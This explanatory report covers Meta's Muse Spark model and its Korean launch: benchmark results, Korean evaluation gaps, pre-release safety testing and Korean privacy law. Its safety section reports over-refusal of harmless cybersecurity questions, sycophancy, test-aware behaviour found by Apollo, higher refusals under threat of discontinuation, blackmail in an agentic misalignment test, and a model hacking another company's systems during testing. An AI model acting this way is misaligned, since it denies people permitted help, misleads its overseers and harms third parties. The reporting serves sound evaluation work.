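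Korean users probably did not have this mode at the launch. In April, Meta promised a gradual release on meta.ai, but its safety report approving the release is dated June 3, three weeks after the Korean launch. Meta named no countries in it, so the mode's arrival in Korea is unconfirmed. The approved version was a text chat without user tools, with the same reasoning settings for everyone.

### How the model handles photos

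Before a language model can process a photo, software must convert it into numbers like those that represent text tokens. Many models use a separate component called an image encoder for this. Doubleword reports that Muse Glimmer has one, but Meta has not disclosed how Muse Spark converts images. The company describes Muse Spark as "natively multimodal", which generally means that training included images from an early stage.

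According to Meta's *Image understanding*, a guide to the API for later versions, a photo about 1,280 pixels across adds roughly 1,300 to 1,500 tokens to a request, and a smaller one adds fewer. The system may resize images. The model can locate objects on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the photo. An object at 500 on the horizontal axis is halfway across, at pixel 640 in a photo 1,280 pixels wide.

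Developers can ask the model for a point on each object, a box around it or a count. Meta recommends having the model mark every object before giving the total, because this works far better than asking for the number alone when objects overlap.

Meta AI seems to have had much the same ability in April. Willison gave it a photo of pelicans on rocks, and it counted 25 and numbered each one. Its object-locating tool offered the same three kinds of output and used the same grid. Willison suspected that the tool was Segment Anything, a separate Meta system that picks out objects in images. The later guide makes it more likely that the tool used Muse Spark itself. So does Meta AI's reply to Willison that the tool could not trace an object's exact outline, which is Segment Anything's speciality.

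Small details in images are harder. For one test with high-resolution screenshots, Meta gave the model an image-cropping tool and noted that tools often improve results on that test. In other visual tests, the model could write Python code to process an image and get a new one back. Willison found that Meta AI could also run Python code on images, so it may be able to enlarge part of a user's photo.

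In a case like Meta's airport snacks, a photo that uses 1,400 tokens and contains 40 packets would have only about 35 tokens for each packet, including its label. The assistant may do better by recognising the product and looking up its protein content than by trying to read the small print, but that would depend on how well it knows Korean brands.

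## How capable the model is, in English and in Korean

In English, Muse Spark came close to the best models available in April 2026. It was strong on images and health questions but well behind on abstract puzzles, coding and long tasks. Results from Meta and independent testers mostly agree on this. Its ability in Korean is much less certain, because nobody appears to have published a Korean-language score for it.

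Meta tested Muse Spark and its rivals at their highest reasoning settings and listed no separate results for Instant mode, the app's default. Someone in Korea who never changes the setting may get noticeably worse answers than the model gave in those tests.

### Scores at launch

The table covers Muse Spark without Contemplating mode. VentureBeat reproduced most of Meta's figures on launch day, and the independent figures come mainly from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Scores are percentages except in the last two rows. A dash means these sources have no comparable figure.

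| Test | Tester | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Artificial Analysis | 39.9 | 41.6 | 44.7 | – |
| HealthBench Hard | Meta | 42.8 | 40.1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Meta | 86.4 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 65.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | Artificial Analysis | 80.5 | – | 82.4 | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Meta | 42.5 | 76.1 | 76.5 | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Meta | 77.4 | – | 80.6 | 80.8 |
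| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Meta | 59.0 | 75.1 | – | – |
| GDPval-AA (rating) | Artificial Analysis | 1427 | 1676 | 1320 | – |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 52 | 57 | 57 | 53 |

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult academic questions, some with images. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium made it because models were already scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Meta reported that Muse Spark scored 42.8% without tools, about three points above the independent result. Differences in the instructions, the grading or the exact version of the model could account for the gap. Meta has a stake in Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, but this is less of a concern because the independent score is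 not much lower than Meta's.

HealthBench Hard has 1,000 of the harder prompts from OpenAI's test of health conversations. Another model grades each answer against a list of criteria written by physicians. Muse Spark's narrow lead over GPT-5.4 is plausible, since Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on its training data, but the result comes from Meta itself. On another medical test, the version of MedXpertQA that includes clinical images such as X-rays, Muse Spark scored lower than Gemini, 78.4 to 81.3.

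ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The model sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Meta used the 120 public puzzles and allowed two attempts at each, so a score of 42.5% means the model solved 51. Anyone can download these puzzles, and some may have been in the training data. Since that could have raised the score, the low result is stronger evidence of a weakness.

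Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether a model can complete practical tasks by typing commands into a computer. Meta ran Muse Spark 15 times on each task with a single command-line tool. For coding and agentic tests, Meta used rivals' self-reported scores where they existed, and those companies may have run their models with more elaborate software. That could explain some of the 16-point gap, but probably not all of it, because Muse Spark also trailed GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a related test run by Artificial Analysis.

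### The two scores for Contemplating mode

In its launch post, Meta reported 58% on Humanity's Last Exam for Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model work on the same problem. Some sources give 50.2% instead, almost certainly because that score was measured without tools. AI Stats, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists the higher score as 58.4% and labels it "with tools". According to its methodology document, Meta tested this mode under the same rules as the ordinary model, both without tools and with a command line and a web browser. Meta blocked four websites in the browser, including Hugging Face and Kaggle, presumably so that the model could not look up the answers.

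| Humanity's Last Exam, Meta's results | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 42.8% | 50.4% |
| Contemplating mode | 50.2% | 58.4% |

On this exam, giving one agent a browser and a command line added seven or eight points, and so did running several copies of the model without those tools. Comparing the headline 58% with the 42.8% for a single agent therefore makes Contemplating mode look about twice as helpful as it was.

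The version that Meta approved in June had no user tools. If that also ruled out web search, the 50.2% score without tools better reflects what users got. With tools, the mode roughly matched OpenAI's equivalent, GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 58.7%.

Meta also reported 38% on FrontierScience Research, a test of research-style science problems. Meta averaged this score over eight attempts per problem but tested Google's comparable Deep Think mode through its website, only once per problem, so a small difference between the two scores would mean little.

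### Independent rankings and Meta's concessions

Outside checks mattered more than usual for this model. Kahn recalls that Meta had published Llama 4 scores from versions it never released, and *Life After Llama* notes that critics alleged Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers.

This time, independent results were close to Meta's. On MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions about images, Meta reported 80.4% and Artificial Analysis measured 80.5%. Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Spark fourth on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from ten tests, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6. Vals AI's *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it third on a different index, with a score of 65.66%. Meta gave both companies access before there was a public API, but they ran their own tests.

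VentureBeat reported Meta's "official" GDPval-AA rating of 1444 alongside the 1427 from Artificial Analysis. Meta took its number from Artificial Analysis' own leaderboard, so the two ratings are not independent measurements. They may differ only because such ratings change as more comparisons are added.

GDPval-AA has models produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations of the kind that people make at work. Judges compare the results in pairs without knowing which model made which. Under the usual formula for ratings of this type, a model rated 249 points below another wins with probability

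1 / (1 + 10<sup>249/400</sup>) ≈ 0.19

Muse Spark would therefore win about one comparison in five against GPT-5.4 and about two in three against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it led by 107 points. It was weak in agentic work, but not behind every leading model.

Muse Spark was weaker at coding, scoring 47 on Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Index, compared with 57 for GPT-5.4 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its launch post, Meta acknowledged "current performance gaps, such as long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows". These gaps probably matter less to someone asking Meta AI about dinner than to a programmer, but they would affect requests such as planning a long trip and making a web page for it.

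The one agentic exception was DeepSearchQA, in which a model has to search the web and return a complete list of answers. Meta reported 74.8% for Muse Spark and 73.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta ran this comparison with its own software and acknowledged that the set-up may not suit other companies' models, so a one-point lead is closer to a tie.

### What a Korean test measures

A translated English test can show whether a model understands Korean sentences, but it is less useful for measuring what the model knows about Korea.

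MMLU, for example, includes questions on American law. Translating them produces Korean questions about American law, which few people in Seoul will ever need to ask. A question written for Korea might look like this invented one:

*A tenant has paid the deposit and moved into a rented flat in Seoul. What else must the tenant do to gain priority over later creditors if the flat is sold at auction? (a) Register the lease with a notary. (b) Report the new address to the local office and have an official date stamped on the lease. (c) Take out home insurance. (d) Nothing, since the signed lease is enough.*

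The answer is (b). A model could read the question perfectly and still choose (a) or (d) because either would be reasonable in another country. Korean deposits are often very large, so the mistake could be expensive.

Several benchmarks test this kind of knowledge. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 35,030 multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects, taken from original Korean exams. Of the 27 models tested, the best publicly available one scored 50.5%. *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces two successors. KMMLU-Redux keeps questions from national technical qualification exams and removes those with serious errors. KMMLU-Pro uses Korean professional licensing exams, so it is closer to the tenancy question above.

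Other tests focus on language and culture. *HAE-RAE Bench*, by Son, Lee and colleagues, covers vocabulary, history, general knowledge and reading comprehension. CLIcK draws on official Korean exams to test both language and culture. In Wizwand's *Korean Culture on CLICK*, a table of results from January 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 82.6 on the cultural part, ahead of K-EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, at 78.8 and the older EXAONE 4.0 at 74.1. All three ran without extended reasoning. A foreign developer can evidently do well on Korean culture, so Meta's being American is little reason to expect a poor score.

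Muse Spark is missing from that table. The tests Meta described at launch include no Korean test, although one, SimpleVQA, has a Chinese part. Limited access may partly explain the lack of results from others. Most researchers had no API until July, and typing a test the size of KMMLU into the app by hand would have been very slow.

Press reviews do not fill the gap. Jinju Hong's April 9 DigitalToday article about using Muse Spark relays a trial of the American service by TechRadar, a technology website. The closest to a Korean trial is the June glasses demonstration that 박 attended, but the glasses may not have used Muse Spark.

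### The gap between English and Korean in comparable models

Two of Muse Spark's launch rivals, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 93 and 92 in Korean on a multilingual version of MMLU, according to Artificial Analysis' *Korean Language*. Both scored 95 in English, according to its *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*. Neither page lists Muse Spark among its top five models for Korean or English, which could mean that it scored lower or that nobody tested it.

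Because these scores are near the maximum, a loss of two or three points is a large proportional increase in wrong answers. Going from 95 to 93 means seven wrong answers in a hundred instead of five, or about 40% more, and going from 95 to 92 means about 60% more. These percentages are approximate because the scores are rounded. Gemini scored 94 in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and French, so Korean was somewhat harder for it than those languages.

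The questions are translations, so the result mainly reflects the effect of language. The gap could be wider for questions about Korean law, schools or history, and models can rank differently when a test counts only culture-specific questions.

Before releasing version 1.1, Meta had copies of the model review real conversations and comment on how the deployment was going. Their comments on non-English conversations included concerns about "multilingual and cultural fidelity" in the model's training and in the software around it. Meta did not name the languages, and a model's remarks about itself are weak evidence, but these are consistent with Meta's statement at the Korean launch that its work on Korean language and culture was unfinished.

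The best guess is that Muse Spark scores a few points lower in Korean than in English on general academic questions, as its rivals do. There is too little evidence for even a rough estimate of its performance on specifically Korean subjects. Meta now has a public API, so running KMMLU-Pro on one of the later versions would be an inexpensive way to get an estimate.

### From Muse Spark 1.1 to Muse Wonder

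Meta has updated the model several times since the launch. Artificial Analysis has also changed its index, usually by adding harder tests, so the same model can score much lower on a later version. These changes lowered the original Muse Spark's score from 52 to 43 and then to an estimated 31. In the following table, scores are comparable within a column but not across a row.

| Model | Index 4.0, April | Index used in July and August | Index 4.3.2 | Index 5.0.2, December |
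|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (original) | 52 | 43 | 31 (estimate) | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | – | 51 | – | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | – | 54 | – | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | – | 37 |
| Muse Ember | – | – | – | 36 |
| Muse Wonder | – | – | – | 44 |

The July column shows a substantial improvement over three months. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) attributes it mainly to gains in science, coding and knowledge. Version 1.1 scored 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 40%, and could take in 1 million tokens at once, up from 262,000.

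A change in how the model handled uncertainty may matter more to people who use the assistant to look things up. AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. The original model answered 45% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 73%, which appears to be the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining. If so, it got about 40% of all questions wrong. Version 1.1 got slightly fewer right, 41%, but only about 22% wrong. Much of the improvement therefore came from declining to answer more often, and little if any from greater knowledge.

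Version 1.2 continued in the same direction. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 38% to 28%, while accuracy fell slightly. The larger gain was in office work, where the model's rating on a revised GDPval-AA rose by 260 points to 1631. The original model scored 1144 on that revision, which again is not comparable with its 1427 at launch. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and on scientific coding fell by a point or two.

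Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2. Alexandr Wang called it "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). The Korean developer community PyTorchKR reports in *Meta, Muse Spark 1.3 출시* (2026) that the model's score for finding the right passage in up to a million tokens of text rose from 55.5 to 98.1, and that it needed about 25% fewer tokens for the same coding work. Meta also trained it to ask about unclear instructions, seek confirmation before doing anything irreversible and say when it could not do something.

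In early December, Meta's highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page was Muse Wonder, introduced in October, with 44. Muse Spark 1.3 had 37, and the much cheaper Muse Ember had 36. Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 in November, apparently on the same version of the index, since Muse Wonder already had 44 then. If so, Meta was much further from the lead than in April, when Muse Spark was five points below the top score.

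The open-weight Muse Spark Open scored 39 in October, according to 정. Two Chinese open models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (46) and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 (45), scored higher. 정 does not say which version of the index was used, so the score is not evidence that the open model is better than Muse Spark 1.3.

It is not publicly known which of these models Meta AI now uses in Korea. The last confirmed replacement was the July change to version 1.1, which probably reached Korea. The Korean app may since have moved to 1.3 or Muse Wonder, but the release of a model to developers is not evidence that Meta also put it in the app.

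## What safety tests found before release

Before Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it tested whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into computer systems or escape human control. Meta could not rule out the weapons risk for the model without safeguards, but it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model inside Meta AI.

Most of the evidence comes from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, 20 days after the model's release and 15 days before the Korean launch. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post from release day, summarises the findings and refers readers to the report for "all of our evaluation results". This wording suggests that the report already existed in some form on April 8, but doesn't show that people outside Meta could read it then.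 The first American users probably had only the summary. If Meta published the report on the date it carries, people in South Korea could have read it before the app launched there.

### How Meta decided to release the model

Meta makes these decisions under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, a set of rules it published on April 8 as an update to its Frontier AI Framework. The rules cover chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and, for the first time, loss of control, which means an AI system acting on its own in ways that people can't easily stop or correct.

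For each kind of risk, Meta describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and the "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. It then tests the model without safeguards. The risk counts as "high" if the model's abilities could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios. In that case, Meta adds safeguards, tests again, and releases the model only if the remaining risk is "moderate or lower".

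Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk was "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Meta rated the model's cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks "moderate or lower" from the start.

The scores behind the "high" rating come mostly from tests of knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, according to Meta. GPT-5.4 scored almost the same, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1%. On a set of multiple-choice biology questions chosen because the knowledge could be misused, Muse Spark scored 88.4%. In another study, experts who answered some of those questions scored about 60%.

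Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practice, so these scores do not show that Muse Spark could help someone succeed. Meta wrote in one passage of its June report that it could not rule out "high risk", and in another that the model had demonstrated abilities that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. The test scores better support the first, more cautious statement.

Meta's safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting people who keep making them, and monitoring users' activity over longer periods. The best public evidence is for the refusals. In BioTIER, a test of hazardous biology questions, Muse Spark refused 98.0% of requests, compared with 74.7% for GPT-5.4. In a similar test about chemical agents, Muse Spark refused 99.4% and GPT-5.4 refused 88.4%.

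Those rates are for individual requests. Someone who divided a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions might get past the refusals, and Meta would have to notice the pattern. Meta keeps most details of this monitoring private so that people can't use them to avoid it. The precaution is reasonable, but outsiders can't verify a large part of the "moderate or lower" rating as a result.

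The rating also applies only to Muse Spark inside Meta AI, where users don't have the model's weights. Someone with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing, a possibility that Meta's June assessment of Contemplating mode explicitly excluded. The April decision covers the Korean app and website but not the downloadable Muse Spark Open.

The people overseeing the decision included Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, its director of alignment and risk, and legal, policy and compliance staff. Wang also runs the laboratory that built the model, so the review was not independent of the people who wanted to release it.

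### The model alone and Meta AI as people use it

Meta published some safety results for Muse Spark alone and others for Meta AI, which adds instructions and filters to the model. These results can differ widely, as in Meta's test of harmless cybersecurity questions. An invented example is how to tell whether someone has broken into a home router. A good assistant should answer such questions, but one that reacts to words like "hack" may refuse.

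Muse Spark alone refused 11.0% of the harmless questions. Meta AI refused 17.6% in Thinking mode and 30.3% in Instant mode, which is the default.

Filters or extra instructions in the app could explain why both modes refused more often than the model alone. The gap between the modes may come from the shorter reasoning in Instant mode. Meta wrote that it had trained Muse Spark on both its safety rules and the reasons for them, and that this protection improves as the model reasons better. A model with little time to reason might then refuse anything that looks risky. The results fit this explanation, but the two modes may also have had different instructions or filters.

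The 30.3% figure applies only to cybersecurity. On OR-Bench, a broader test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the model alone refused 8.0%. Instant mode's high rate of needless refusals also doesn't mean it was better at stopping dangerous requests, and it could have been worse.

Sycophancy, or flattering agreement, showed the opposite pattern. A sycophantic assistant might praise a weak business plan because its owner seems proud of it, or drop a correct answer when the user objects. On Meta's internal test, where lower is better, Muse Spark alone scored 62.9% and Meta AI in Thinking mode scored 50.1%. The instructions Meta adds in the app may have included one to be more candid.

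The exact scores depend on how the test is set up. In July, Meta listed 57.9% for the original model on its internal sycophancy test, five points below the April figure, possibly because it had changed the questions or the scoring. The 12.8-point improvement in Thinking mode is larger than that five-point difference, so it is probably real. Still, 50.1% is a poor result for an assistant that people may ask about their health or money.

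Muse Spark was also easier than some of its leading rivals to manipulate into breaking its rules.

### A model that recognises tests

Safety tests can be a poor guide to how an AI model usually behaves if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may behave better during the test. Researchers call this ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the release. Meta reported in its launch post that Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated.

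Meta found signs of evaluation awareness in 19.8% of samples from public tests and 2.0% from its internal tests. Public tests are easier to recognise because they can end up in a model's training data. Meta's internal tests may also look more like ordinary requests. Either explanation would make the internal tests a better guide to how the model behaves with real users.

Both rates could be too low. Researchers usually detect evaluation awareness by looking for passages where the model writes that it may be in a test. If Meta did the same, it would have missed cases where the model recognised a test but didn't write that it had.

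Meta checked 20 evaluations and found that the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour in three. It decided this was no reason to hold back the release, because those three evaluations concerned alignment (how well the model keeps to its intended aims and rules) rather than hazardous abilities or tendencies.

This argument is strongest for the chemical and biological rating before safeguards. A model that recognised a test might withhold information and so appear less dangerous than it is. But Meta had already rated Muse Spark "high", so withheld information could not have led Meta to skip the safeguards.

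The argument is weaker for the rating after safeguards. If the model refuses more often when it suspects a test, a 98.0% refusal rate could overstate how often it refuses real users. Separate filters and monitoring offer some protection because they do not depend on whether the model suspects a test.

Meta's case for its risk ratings is weakest for loss of control. It rated this risk "moderate or lower" partly because of how the model behaved, and alignment tests are among the main ways to measure that. Finding an effect in three of 20 evaluations therefore casts more doubt on this rating than on the others. Meta also reasoned that Muse Spark could not act autonomously at a dangerous level. That is plausible for a model that was well behind its rivals on long tasks, but it will become less reassuring as Meta's models improve.

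In June, Meta tested whether the model deliberately underperformed in Contemplating mode. When testers threatened to discontinue the model, it refused many more questions, but its accuracy on those it answered stayed about the same. Its written reasoning suggested that it was refusing for safety reasons, not to hide its abilities. This evidence is useful, but it depends partly on whether the written reasoning accurately reflects why the model acted.

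Meta's decision to release a chat assistant was defensible because the most serious rating did not depend on whether the model recognised that it was being tested, although the alignment scores are less reliable.

### What the assistant reveals about its user

An assistant that remembers what users tell it can reveal personal information in the wrong context. For example, a user might mention a medical condition and later ask the assistant to write to a landlord about a broken heater. The assistant should leave out the condition because the landlord doesn't need to know about it.

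The CIMemories test measures how well a model makes this kind of judgement when it has a store of personal information about a user. Meta reported 78.3% for Muse Spark, apparently the share of private details the model revealed where it should not have. Meta added that the test concerns uses of the model as an agent, which the company did not offer at the time.

That caveat is partly fair. In a chat app, the user sees the letter to the landlord and can delete a sentence before sending it, while an agent that sends the letter itself gives the user no such chance. But people do not always read drafts closely, so the result has some relevance to the chat app too.

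The caveat also became less useful within months, once Meta opened version 1.1 to developers and released the Muse agent. Both use later models, so the 78.3% result does not apply to them. If Meta brings Muse to Korea, a new result on this test would be more relevant than most of the scores it published in April.

### Users under 18

Meta applies its content policies to everyone and additional rules to users under 18. In October 2025, it said PG-13 would guide what its AI tells teenagers. This American film rating warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. The policies Meta tested Muse Spark against before release also cover child safety, violence and criminal activity.

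Rules for teenagers work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. A 15-year-old who enters an adult's date of birth may get the adult rules unless Meta detects the false age some other way. A filter that catches an unsuitable answer in English might also miss the same answer in Korean slang. There are no published results for teenagers using Meta AI in Korea.

### Whether the tests covered Korean

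Meta tested whether Muse Spark produced forbidden content in groups of the languages people use most on its services, but it did not publish how often the model broke the rules in these groups. It is unclear whether any of the groups included Korean.

A low average rate of rule-breaking across a group of languages could hide a problem in one of them. If a model broke the rules in 1% of cases in nine languages and 11% in a tenth, the average would be only 2%. A separate result for Korean would therefore be much more useful than a group average.

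Meta also examined cultural values, but there is no confirmed result for Korea. Meta also wrote that Muse Spark was "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias" but did not name the countries whose politics it had tested. A model could handle American arguments about gun control fairly and still give a one-sided answer about policy toward North Korea.

The English safety results are still of some use in judging the Korean service. A model that has learned why a request is dangerous will probably refuse many versions of it in Korean, and monitoring that looks at patterns of activity may not depend much on language. But the size of any gap between the two languages is unknown. The Korean service might miss more harmful requests than the English one, or refuse more harmless ones.

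The July report on version 1.1 is over 100 pages long, and none of its section headings mentions languages or cultures.

### Contemplating mode and version 1.1

Meta published safety reports on Contemplating mode in June and on version 1.1 in July. The table compares some of their results with the original model's. Figures are percentages, and a dash means Meta listed no separate result in its summary.

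| Test | Better result | Muse Spark | Contemplating mode | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology requests refused (BioTIER) | Higher | 98.0 | 95.4 | 97.7 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | Higher | 89.1 | 82.5 | 95.7 |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions refused | Lower | 11.0 | – | 5.7 |
| Harmless general requests refused (OR-Bench) | Lower | 8.0 | – | 4.8 |
| Sycophancy | Lower | 57.9 | – | 49.2 |
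| Agentic Misalignment | Lower | 47.7 | – | 1.1 |

For Contemplating mode, Meta repeated only the tests that it thought longer reasoning might affect. The mode scored 93.7% on ProtocolQA, a test of knowledge about laboratory procedures, compared with 87.3% for the ordinary model. It was somewhat less likely to refuse hazardous biology requests and did worse on MASK, which tests whether pressure to lie makes a model contradict the answers it gives without that pressure. Meta kept the same risk ratings and safeguards.

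The comparison is not exact because Meta generally tested Contemplating mode with Meta AI's protections in place, while the other two columns are for models without the app's filters. Filters should have raised the refusal rate for biology requests, so Contemplating mode's lower rate is a little more worrying than it looks, although at 95.4% it still matched Claude Opus 4.6.

The risk ratings changed more with version 1.1, for which Meta could no longer rule out "high" cybersecurity risk before safeguards. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. On ExploitGym, a harder test, version 1.1 succeeded only 0.8% of the time, against 14.8% for GPT-5.5, so here too the "high" rating reflects caution more than proof of danger. Meta added safeguards and rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

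Meta based this assessment mainly on the API, which gives developers more tools and control than the app. It treated the API's added risk as an upper limit for all its products that use version 1.1, including Meta AI. This is a sensible way to estimate the danger from misuse, but less informative about how the app treats ordinary users. For example, the drop in needless refusals from 11.0% to 5.7% is for the model alone, so Instant mode may have improved by more or less.

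The largest improvement was on Agentic Misalignment, which puts a model in charge of tasks at a fictional company and gives it a reason to do something harmful, such as blackmail. The original model did so in 47.7% of tests, which shows that it was unsuited to running a company's email unsupervised. The rate doesn't predict how often Meta AI would act this way in conversations, because the scenarios deliberately put the model under pressure and give it powers that a chat assistant usually lacks.

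The fall to 1.1% could mean that Meta trained the model to behave better, that the newer model more often recognises this well-known test, or both. Version 1.1 also scored 55.1%, up from 29.3%, on a Google DeepMind test of situational awareness, which measures how well a model can work out facts about itself and its surroundings. That ability is different from recognising a safety test, but the higher score makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

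The other gains are easier to accept. Meta reported that version 1.1 was much harder to manipulate than the original, and outside testers also found it more resistant. Korean users seem likely to have received this version in July. If they did, it was probably safer than the assistant Meta launched there in May.

### The testing incident of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, one of Meta's models entered another company's computer systems during a change to a test. CNN reported the incident that August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and Meta confirmed it.

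Tests of hacking ability are supposed to run on dedicated computers with no connection to anyone else's. If that separation fails, a model may attack a real system as if it were part of the test. This is almost the reverse of the problem Apollo found, because here the danger can arise when a model wrongly treats a real situation as a test.

The incident is weak evidence about the Korean app, where Meta controls which tools the assistant can use, but stronger evidence about the company's control over its own experiments. A rating of "moderate or lower" for a finished product does not cover harm that a model causes during testing.

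## Personal data and AI rules in Korea

Meta's general privacy policy lets the company store what people send to Meta AI, have staff review some of it, train models on it and move it between countries. In December 2025, Meta began using AI chats to choose ads but excluded South Korea. It is unconfirmed whether that exclusion still applied after Meta AI launched there.

The Korean laws that matter most are the Personal Information Protection Act, which governs how companies collect and use personal data, and the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, and adds duties specific to AI services. The privacy law constrains Meta more because its penalties are far larger and its enforcer, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has repeatedly used it against the company.

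### What happens to a photographed medical bill

A user in Seoul might photograph a hospital bill and ask Meta AI to explain the charges. The photo would show a name, a hospital, dates and treatments. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) is a useful guide to what Meta may do with the photo, but this is the US version, in force since December 16, 2025. Korean law and Meta's terms for Korea may be stricter on some points.

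Meta collects people's "interactions with AI at Meta", including the messages and other content they exchange with the assistant. If a user uploads a photo of a medical bill and asks about it, the photo, the question and the answer presumably all count. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) points out that Meta also records what other people tell the assistant about a user. If the bill belongs to the user's mother, Meta receives her health information without her consent.

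Meta sets no fixed storage period for a photo of a bill. It decides case by case, keeping information as long as needed to run its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or other people's interests. Users can delete their conversations, and Meta said it would not use deleted content for future training, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). That statement does not cover a photo Meta has already used to train a model, and deleting the chat does not undo that training.

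Software does most of the processing, but people review some information to improve Meta's products and enforce its rules. Meta says it removes identifying details "in some cases". It does not say how often people review AI chats, or whether a reviewer would see the patient's name.

The policy also allows Meta to use the content of AI chats to train and develop its AI, both for its own products and for third parties. That part of the policy makes no exception for photos or health information. Axios reported in 2024 that Meta could train on photos taken with Ray-Ban Meta glasses if they were part of a question to the assistant. At that time, Meta let people opt out of training only in Brazil and Europe. It is unconfirmed whether Korean users could opt out in May 2026.

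The photo of the bill probably leaves Korea as well. Meta shares information among its offices and data centres worldwide and with partners and service providers, and it lists AI chats among the data it transfers. A user cannot tell from the general text which country or contractor would receive this photo. Someone who only wants the charges explained can avoid much of the risk by covering the name and any identity number before taking the picture.

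Meta may be interested in a photo even if the user never sends it to the assistant. In November 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined Meta 805 million euros, about 1.19 trillion won, over access to Android users' photos and videos through the Facebook app without explicit consent (박, 2026, *伊, 메타에 1.2조원 과징금…이용자 데이터 미동의 접근 혐의*). The decision concerned a different app in a different country, so it is not evidence that Meta AI does the same in Korea.

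### AI chats, ads and recommendations

Meta (2025) announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts, reels and ads they see. Its example was a chat about hiking, which might lead to recommendations for hiking groups or ads for boots. The change took effect on December 16. People who used Meta AI could not opt out, according to Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025), though they could still adjust their general ad settings.

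Meta promised not to show ads based on conversations about certain topics, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. A question about hospital charges should therefore not lead to an ad for a clinic. It is less clear whether a follow-up question about paying the bill in instalments could lead to an ad, because debt is not on Meta's list. The promise covers only ads. Meta says in its privacy policy that it uses specially protected information that people choose to provide, such as health information, to personalise features and content.

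Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Meta's policy of targeting ads based on chatbot interactions would not cover South Korea, the United Kingdom or the European Union, "at least initially". MediaPost's *Meta To Sell Targeted Ads Based On User Interactions With Chatbot* attributed the exclusion to stricter privacy laws. Meta's own announcement was vaguer, mentioning "most regions" and a hope of extending the change everywhere soon.

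Meta lost little from the exclusion in December 2025, when the assistant was not officially available in Korea. The exclusion became more valuable to users after the May launch. Meta has not publicly confirmed that it still applies, but it probably did in early December 2026. Meta promises to notify users before material changes to its policy, and ending the exclusion would have carried an obvious legal risk, given the Commission's earlier decisions on consent for advertising.

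### Public posts as training data

Meta very probably trains its models partly on Korean users' public posts. It acknowledged in 2023 that it had trained its generative AI features partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos. Its current policy still lists public content as training data and makes no exception for Korea. People in Korea may therefore have contributed training data years before they could use the assistant. The policy also covers public photos posted by friends, since it lists content that "you or others" share.

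Europeans have a clearer way than Koreans to object to Meta's use of their posts for AI training. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Meta would train on Europeans' public posts from May 27 and had offered them an opt-out. Korean law gives people a general right to ask a company to stop processing their data, but the company can refuse on some grounds. Making such a request is harder than filling in a form designed for AI training, and less certain to succeed.

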